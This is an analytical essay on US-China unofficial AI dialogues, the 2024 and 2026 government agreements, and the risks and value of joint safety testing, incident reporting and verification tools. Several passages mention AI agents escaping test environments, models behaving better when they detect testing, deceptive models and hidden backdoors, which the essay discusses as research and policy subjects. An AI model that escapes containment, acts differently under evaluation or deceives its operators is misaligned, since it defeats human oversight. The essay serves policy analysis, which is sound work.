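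The nuclear statement therefore does fairly well on the second test, whether an idea reached officials by a traceable path. The experts had strong government connections and put the idea in writing first, but nobody has published a record of a Chinese participant briefing a Chinese leader. The same gap makes it hard to judge what Pugwash scientists achieved in Moscow. The third test is whether policy changed. China publicly accepted a principle it had not accepted before, but nobody outside its government can tell whether its nuclear forces operate any differently.

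The governments might have agreed on the statement anyway. Kimmel writes that they launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so Chinese officials could have heard the American case directly. Xi also gave up very little by agreeing. But the Brookings talks continued through 2022 and 2023, when relations were poor, so improving relations cannot explain everything the experts achieved. Without the experts, Biden might not have secured the statement before he left office, two months after the Lima meeting.

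### The 2026 agreements

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) is a good test of influence because the participants wrote down specific requests almost a year before the September 2026 summit. They asked for official talks on AI safety, with a focus on testing methods that would work in both countries. They also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a separate high-level dialogue on losing control of AI, and they thought each country should promise not to launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

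Two scholars put forward ideas for an incident channel as their personal views, not in texts agreed with Americans. In May 2026, before Trump visited Beijing, Xiao Qian proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. During the visit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published similar ideas about incident reporting and early warning. Concordia AI collected both proposals in its newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

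| Unofficial proposal | What the governments did |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions (Brookings and Tsinghua, April 2024) | Affirmed it in November 2024 |
| Appropriate human oversight of AI-enabled weapons (Brookings and Tsinghua, April 2024) | Agreed on human involvement in major military operations, according to Bessent in November 2026 |
| Official talks on AI safety (National Committee, October 2025) | Agreed to hold them in May 2026 |
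| Compatible testing methods (National Committee, October 2025) | Announced no agreement |
| Communication about AI incidents (Xiao and Cai, May 2026) | Agreed to set up a channel in September 2026 |
| No cyberattacks on AI data centres (National Committee, October 2025) | Announced no agreement |
| A dialogue between laboratories and safety experts on loss of control (National Committee, October 2025) | Announced no agreement |

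The governments mostly adopted the dialogues' general proposals and left out the detailed ones. This weakens the case that the dialogues influenced policy, because many people could have suggested official talks. A promise to leave data centres alone would have been much easier to trace to the dialogues.

The incident channel is a more specific idea, but also an obvious one. Governments have set up hotlines for dangerous technology since the Cold War, and the scientists in Venice asked for incident reporting in 2024. Bessent presented the channel as an American proposal. He may have got the idea from an American who attended a track two meeting, but neither he nor anyone else involved in the negotiations has said so.

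Events could have persuaded both governments without any help from the dialogues. Just before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Over the summer, AI agents escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies. Reports of those attacks could have been enough to convince Bessent that the two countries should be able to warn each other.

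The agreement on military operations also goes further than at least one Chinese participant had advised. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre wanted to extend the nuclear principle to other powerful strategic weapons and suggested starting with expert discussions of which ones to include, but warned against rushing into substantive military talks. If Bessent described the November agreement accurately, the leaders skipped that preparation.

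The unofficial talks pass the second test less convincingly for 2026 than for 2024, and they do badly on the fourth, which is whether the result would have happened anyway. They may still have helped officials prepare. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, took part in several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and called them "very substantive". The participants could have passed what they heard to officials before the September summit, though Sacks did not say they had.

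### Has Chinese thinking changed?

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. At the Brookings event in January 2025, the American moderator, Ryan Hass, said that Chinese colleagues had seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre agreed that there was a gap, and said that Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as something people build up through experience without ever completing it, and that Chinese companies were more interested in practical uses.

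Chinese publications sounded more worried about AI by 2026. Just before the May summit, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI safety a challenge shared by China and the United States. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems.

An essay published in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative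 Chinese outlet.

The essay is good evidence that people close to the Party leadership now take these dangers seriously, or at least want readers to think so. But it isn't a policy, and it can't have caused the September agreement because it came out afterwards. It was also about global governance, where China wants more influence, and a government asking for new international rules has a reason to emphasise the danger.

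The International Dialogues on AI Safety could have contributed to the change. Scientists at the dialogues had discussed self-replicating AI in Beijing in 2024 and deceptive AI in Shanghai in 2025. But Chinese researchers also run their own tests and read foreign research. The warning from the Chinese foreign policy think tank cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, and used Claude Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. The think tank's analysts could have read the report without ever meeting Bengio. The new models probably influenced officials more than the meetings or the report, since officials could see what the models did.

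Shanahan has noticed a change within the dialogues too, telling NPR that Chinese participants now admit they are behind in some areas but think AI is "too important not to have these dialogues". This observation is more useful than a general claim of trust because the participants were conceding a weakness, but it depends on one American's impression of what they meant.

### Which topics look promising?

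Researchers have also tried to identify topics the two countries could usefully discuss. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared the risks and approaches to managing AI described in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, using the original-language texts. They found strong or moderate overlap on making systems reliable, explaining how algorithms work and involving many kinds of people in governance.

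Similar words can hide different aims, though. The National Committee's participants noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who uses it may be thinking of an unreliable model or of foreign interference. A study of documents also can't show whether diplomats could agree on anything.

Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from track two talks or AI safety, to rate 12 topics from 1 to 5 for importance and for the chance of progress. Some of the topics came from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open source software. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

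Kimmel's sample of thirteen people is too small to prove much, and he found most of them through his own contacts. The difference still matters because the people who run unofficial dialogues may overestimate what governments will accept, though the former officials may be too pessimistic after years of failed talks. The September texts are too vague to show which group was right. Topics with high combined scores for importance and progress included chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI and the danger from non-state actors.

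### Complaints about the dialogues

One complaint is that the same people keep meeting. Brookings has praised its "consistent teams", and Li describes a field held together by a dense network of colleagues. The organisers reply that candour takes time. Meserole thought private dinners in the first few months helped the group keep going through the pandemic, when it could meet only online. Xiao said nearly 30 Chinese experts contributed, including many who could not attend every meeting. Both replies are reasonable, but colleagues who know each other well can start to mistake their own agreement for agreement between their countries.

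Others doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely. Li notes that Chinese AI institutions are closer to the state than American ones, so a Western researcher can't easily tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or an official message. Sacks argues that people talk more candidly in private because they don't have to reach a public consensus. A Chinese expert's independence matters a great deal if Americans want to know whether they have changed anyone's mind, but it may not matter much if the aim is to find out what Beijing might accept.

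Some American policymakers object that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk (Guest and Williams, 2024). Kimmel adds that either government might want talks only to look responsible or to delay binding rules. Supporters, including former American officials in July 2026, reply that official AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Unofficial talks could provide some of this insight without requiring the government to give anything up.

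The most serious criticism is that the results rarely reach policymakers. Li says that the Americans who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups. For example, the US standards agency has no procedure for considering the glossary's definitions. Li suggests that governments hire more people from the dialogues, and gives the example of Jade Leung, who left an Oxford AI governance research centre and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI safety institute. But Leung joined the British government, so her career doesn't show that the dialogues have influenced Washington or Beijing.

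Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economics dialogue, told NPR that unofficial talks could "buy time" and prepare the ground but could not replace leadership. After the September summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks mattered, however limited at first, because they gave people in China a "green light from the top" to engage.

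## What could American and Chinese researchers safely study or demonstrate together?

American and Chinese researchers could probably test openly released AI models together and agree on a format for incident reports without revealing much. They could also develop tools for checking how a rival uses its computers, though trying these out in working data centres would be riskier. In 1988, American seismologists measured a Soviet nuclear test at Semipalatinsk, which helped them judge the size of other explosions they had not been invited to measure. None of this joint AI work would give researchers a comparable ability to judge what they had not been invited to inspect.

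### Why a model is harder to check than a bomb

Foreign seismometers can record a nuclear test without the testing country's permission, but an AI model, like a germ weapons laboratory, gives off no such signal. Researchers can test a model only if they can run it or send it questions, so a joint test of one model is weak evidence about another that a company or an army keeps secret. The secret model may have different training, fewer safeguards or more powerful tools.

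A model is also a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Deleting a model in front of inspectors therefore proves less than destroying a missile, because the company may have kept a copy. Models change too. The Carnegie Endowment compares testing them to crash-testing cars, but notes that developers keep updating models after release and users keep discovering new capabilities.

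Even tests of the right model can miss a danger. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a team that tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Unlike a warhead, a model may also behave better when it detects a test, which makes that chance higher still. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that such behaviour has become more common, and that developers could fail to notice dangerous capabilities before release.

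Safety research can also make AI more capable, whereas better locks on a plutonium store don't make the bombs more powerful. In one standard method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also more useful.

Private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. In April 2026 Anthropic set up a project to help other organisations protect themselves against the kind of cyberattacks that its Mythos model had made possible. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the American government also restricted foreign access to Mythos. A joint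 test using such a model would therefore need both the company's consent and the government's permission.

### Where AI is easier

Large data centres are hard to hide because their buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power lines show up in satellite pictures. A United Nations scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Outsiders can evidently learn a good deal about where the computers are, but much less easily what they are being used for or by whom, especially since Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad.

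Chinese developers also release almost all their models openly, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. American researchers can download these models and test them without Beijing's permission. Two teams can confirm that they have exactly the same model by comparing hashes, short codes that change if anything in the file changes. Nuclear inspectors have no equally simple way to confirm that two warheads are identical.

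This openness has limits. A company may release one model and keep a stronger one private, and users can remove the safeguards from any model they download. Because the leading American models are closed, American researchers can already learn more about Chinese models than Chinese researchers can about American ones. The Americans therefore have less to gain from a joint test of a Chinese model, and the Chinese have reason to ask for something in return.

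### Four ways cooperation could backfire

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the most detailed analysis of these dangers. They identify four:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in ways that are dangerous.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
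- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then apply this list to four kinds of research, and judge that verification tools and common protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than shared infrastructure and model evaluations.

These are reasoned judgements rather than findings from past leaks, and some of the people who reached them are employed by organisations that promote such cooperation. The paper also doesn't assess how much each kind of research would help, and a subject can be safe to share because it doesn't matter much.

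### Shared test methods

If American and Chinese researchers shared test methods, they would exchange sample tasks, scoring rules and instructions for running a model. That exchange would reveal which dangers each side takes seriously and how well it can detect them.

The most sensitive part is elicitation, the tricks testers use to get a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", an example from Bucknall and colleagues, greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their systems. A rival that learns a new trick like this gets a better model as well as a better test. A precise score for a dangerous ability can also guide anyone trying to create that ability.

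Carnegie would start with tests for extreme risks, which matter most but are the hardest to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to cover the difficult steps, so the test would be useful to someone building one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sticking to less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers. That would be safer, but it would leave out the dangers that led the two governments to talk.

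Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a compromise called "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Testers would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and ways of getting round safeguards. American and Chinese researchers could do the same. They could agree on how many attempts a model gets and how to score it, while each side writes its own weapons questions.

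Politics also limits what the two countries can do together. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that Americans would not help Beijing test its censorship systems, but that the two countries could work on standard tests to run on powerful models before release. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging evaluation methods but says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

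### Incident reporting

Researchers could design a common incident report form with very little risk, because a blank form contains no secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think the form could be based on a common definition of an incident.

Sharing a completed report is riskier. If an American company explained exactly how its agent had escaped from a test, someone could use the explanation to attack the company's systems before it had fixed them. China would also learn how quickly American officials find out about such failures. A first report could therefore leave out how the agent had escaped. The time, the type of harm, the systems affected and whether the agent was still active would be enough for China to protect its hospitals.

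China Daily reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. Discussing public incidents would leak almost nothing, but it would also tell each side little that it couldn't read in the news. It would mainly be useful as practice, because officials who had reviewed old cases together would understand the other side's terms when a new incident occurs.

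Even a good form is useless if the other side doesn't respond. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident.

### Verification tools

In this research, verification means checking a specific claim, while evaluation means looking for facts that nobody has claimed. For example, a verification tool could confirm or refute a company's claim that it trained a model on a certain set of data. Bucknall and colleagues consider such tools relatively safe because they can be limited to facts that both sides already know.

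Inspectors might be able to check a limit on computing without looking at the model. Suppose two states agreed to limit any training run to 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips can perform up to 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would need at least 116 days to reach the limit. If inspectors knew that the chips had been running for only 30 days, they could rule out a breach at that site. The company could still have exceeded the limit by combining several data centres or by starting from a model it had trained elsewhere.

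Inspectors might see too much, because anyone counting chips can also notice which chips they are, what weaknesses they have and how guards protect them. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, addressed a comparable problem by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed limit on resolution. Designers of AI verification tools could try a similar approach with devices that report only how much the chips have been used.

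A rival that helped build the tool might hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing the design and paying people to find flaws. Outsiders would have a good chance of finding a crude backdoor in software, but a hidden change to a chip could be much harder to find.

A more basic objection is that the United States and China have not agreed to any limit on training that such tools could check. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings event as Chan that arms control was not yet a suitable framework, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. That is a reason not to expect a treaty soon, but it is a weak reason to delay the research, because the methods are still immature and governments that decide they want a limit may not be willing to wait several years for a way to check it. Seismologists had already worked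 out how to correct the estimates of Soviet tests by the time politicians became interested.

### How models deceive or resist correction

Sheehan has suggested that the two countries exchange methods for evaluating the risk of losing control of AI and for testing systems that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. He also asked how to build test environments that models can't escape from. Both countries have an interest in the answers, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in either country could do damage in both.

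Researchers could do much of this work on small open models. For instance, they could train one to hide a mistake from its operator, then have teams in both countries try to detect the deception. This would show how good each team's detection methods were but reveal little about either country's best models. However, a method that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one.

Successful research would have military uses. A general who can't rely on an AI system to obey will hesitate to use it, so a rival that learns to make its systems obedient may put them into more weapons. But an unreliable system in a rival's arsenal is dangerous to everyone, which is why the United States once shared the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. The case for sharing is strongest for methods that detect or contain a disobedient model, and weaker for training methods that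 also make the model better at its job. Bucknall and colleagues similarly think that testing the systems that monitor a model carries less risk than testing the model itself.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, would go further and have both governments declare the latest research on aligning and controlling AI a public good, which researchers would share publicly. Publication would at least be fair, since neither government would need to wonder what the other was holding back from a private exchange. But it would also make any capability gains from the research available to everyone, including criminals.

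### What researchers already do together

American and Chinese researchers already write more AI research together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and kept that position in the later years they covered. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they can't show whether later political tension had an effect. Most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-authors.

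Past cooperation partly supports both sides of the argument about leakage. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced a way to build much deeper neural networks, which advanced AI around the world. But American companies' joint ventures also helped the Chinese technology industry considerably, and Kai-Fu Lee, the lab's first head, later founded a leading Chinese AI company.

Larger groups have agreed on what to study. Singapore's government hosted a conference in April 2025 that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research with 88 signatories from 11 countries. China Focus reports that Chinese researchers were among them. The signatories did not commit to sharing results, but their agreement showed that Singapore could bring American and Chinese researchers together when their governments were barely talking about AI.

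The American government has become less involved in international scientific reports on AI. The United States and China both took part in the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in May 2024. For the second full edition, in February 2026, China had a nominee on the expert advisory panel and the United States did not. Individual Americans still helped write it, two Tsinghua University professors were senior advisers, and American companies including OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed it. Unfortunately, no major Chinese AI developer was among the industry reviewers, and these companies know things about their own models that professors may not.

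The United Nations appointed its own panel of 40 experts in the same month. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, AP (2026) reported. China's representative asked the panel to focus on helping countries develop their own AI abilities, according to the UN (2026). Two Americans and two Chinese still serve on the panel, because its members do not represent governments. The founders of the Vienna institute also found a way to include people whose governments disagreed.

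The panel can summarise published research, but it can't order a company to open a model. Its usefulness to Washington and Beijing will depend partly on whether American officials read a report from a body their government voted against.

National AI institutes have gone beyond reports and run tests together, but without China. Their international network has ten members. Its American member, CAISI, hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" at later ones, according to its parent standards agency, NIST (2026). The American and British institutes also tested an OpenAI model together before its release in 2024.

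The United States has been less active in the network's own tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and lists neither the United States nor China among the participants. Both were also missing from a larger exercise on AI agents, although it included tasks in Mandarin. The two countries could learn from these exercises if they want to test models together, but they would need a new arrangement.

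### Summits and other showcases

AI summits have mostly reflected relations between governments. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. China did not join the governments' statement in Seoul the next year, though one of its leading developers, Zhipu AI, signed the companies' pledges, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. The United States refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in 2025.

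By the summer of 2026 the two countries were holding rival events. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 countries, including the United States, signed a statement on AI opportunities at a meeting in Washington in June. At China's conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States and China both attended UN talks in Geneva between these events, but the United States sent only working-level officials.

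A Chinese state research academy in Geneva invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. The invitation was public and addressed to everyone, so making it required little of China. An American institute could find out how serious the offer was by asking for a particular test and the data behind it.

China also uses its annual internet conference in Wuzhen to show that it welcomes foreign developers. Days before the November 2026 meeting, the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The conference and the order were both consistent with what the two governments already wanted.

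No proposal for an AI counterpart to Apollo-Soyuz has become prominent. The closest idea in scale is an international computing centre for safety research, which Bucknall and colleagues compare to the International Space Station. It would give researchers an expensive machine that neither country could easily abandon. But powerful chips can also be used to make AI more capable, and in November 2026 the United States was still tightening limits on China's access to them. An American president could hardly defend giving Chinese scientists the same chips in a shared laboratory.

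A joint exercise would be much cheaper. In 2024 some analysts expected official talks to lead eventually to joint safety exercises, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed "joint or parallel" exercises based on imagined AI crises. Two teams might try to contain a simulated runaway agent on television. This would teach the participants something about working together, but organisers who want a success can choose an easy problem and rehearse it, whereas the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft had to dock in orbit.

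### A joint test that either side could check

Researchers could make a demonstration more convincing by letting a team in each country repeat it. They would choose an open model and publish its hash, then agree on the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. Each team would run the test on its own computers and seal its results before seeing the other's. Afterwards they would publish everything, including the full record of what the model did.

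Some disagreement between the two teams' results would be normal. Suppose each team tests the model on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the same large collection, and the model's failure rate across the whole collection is 40%. Chance alone would usually leave the two results within about four percentage points of each other. If one team reported 40% and the other 52%, they would have good reason to look for a difference in their methods.

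They would probably find one. *International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the test on agents, describes how hard it was to get dependable results even among friendly countries. The participants used other AI models to judge whether the agents had acted safely, and these judges disagreed with humans about 23% to 28% of the time. In the cybersecurity tests, the agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the test itself may have caused some of those failures. The organisers also kept the models anonymous, which was reasonable for a first look at methods but stops outsiders from repeating the test.

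If the American and Chinese results matched, officials in each country would have a reason to believe the other's test reports on open models. They could also use the agreed method to decide whether an incident was serious. But a hidden model, unlike a Soviet nuclear explosion, leaves no recording for outsiders to re-examine, so a government would still have to let someone run the test on it.

### Which steps would be costly signals?

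Almost everything that is safe to share is weak evidence of trustworthiness. A government planning to exploit its rival could attend every summit, sign a list of research priorities and help design an incident form without losing anything. China's open models are useful to other countries' researchers, but they are not much better evidence. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese developers release the models to get their technology into as many systems as possible, a goal that would appeal to a government with almost any intentions.

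A very expensive or risky step isn't necessarily informative either. If the United States let Chinese researchers examine the weights of its best closed model, it would risk losing one of its most valuable technologies. An American government that sincerely wanted to cooperate would fear that loss as much as one that did not. A refusal would therefore be poor evidence of bad intentions, and Chinese officials should not treat such access as the test of American sincerity.

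The best signals would expose broken promises without revealing technical secrets. If the two countries agreed to limit some kind of training, admitting inspectors with limited instruments to a data centre would be much riskier for a government breaking the agreement than for one keeping it. Without an agreed limit, inspectors would learn less from a visit, though a government with a secret military project might still avoid one. Alerting the rival to an embarrassing incident would also be a good signal, especially if the rival had not yet discovered it.

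Even a joint test could be a modest signal if a government gave up some control over it. For example, the government could let the rival's researchers choose the tasks for one of its closed models, have its own staff run them, and promise in advance to publish the score. The rival would not get access to the weights, but it would need a way to confirm which model produced the answers. A government that wanted to hide that its model was dangerous would have a strong reason to refuse.
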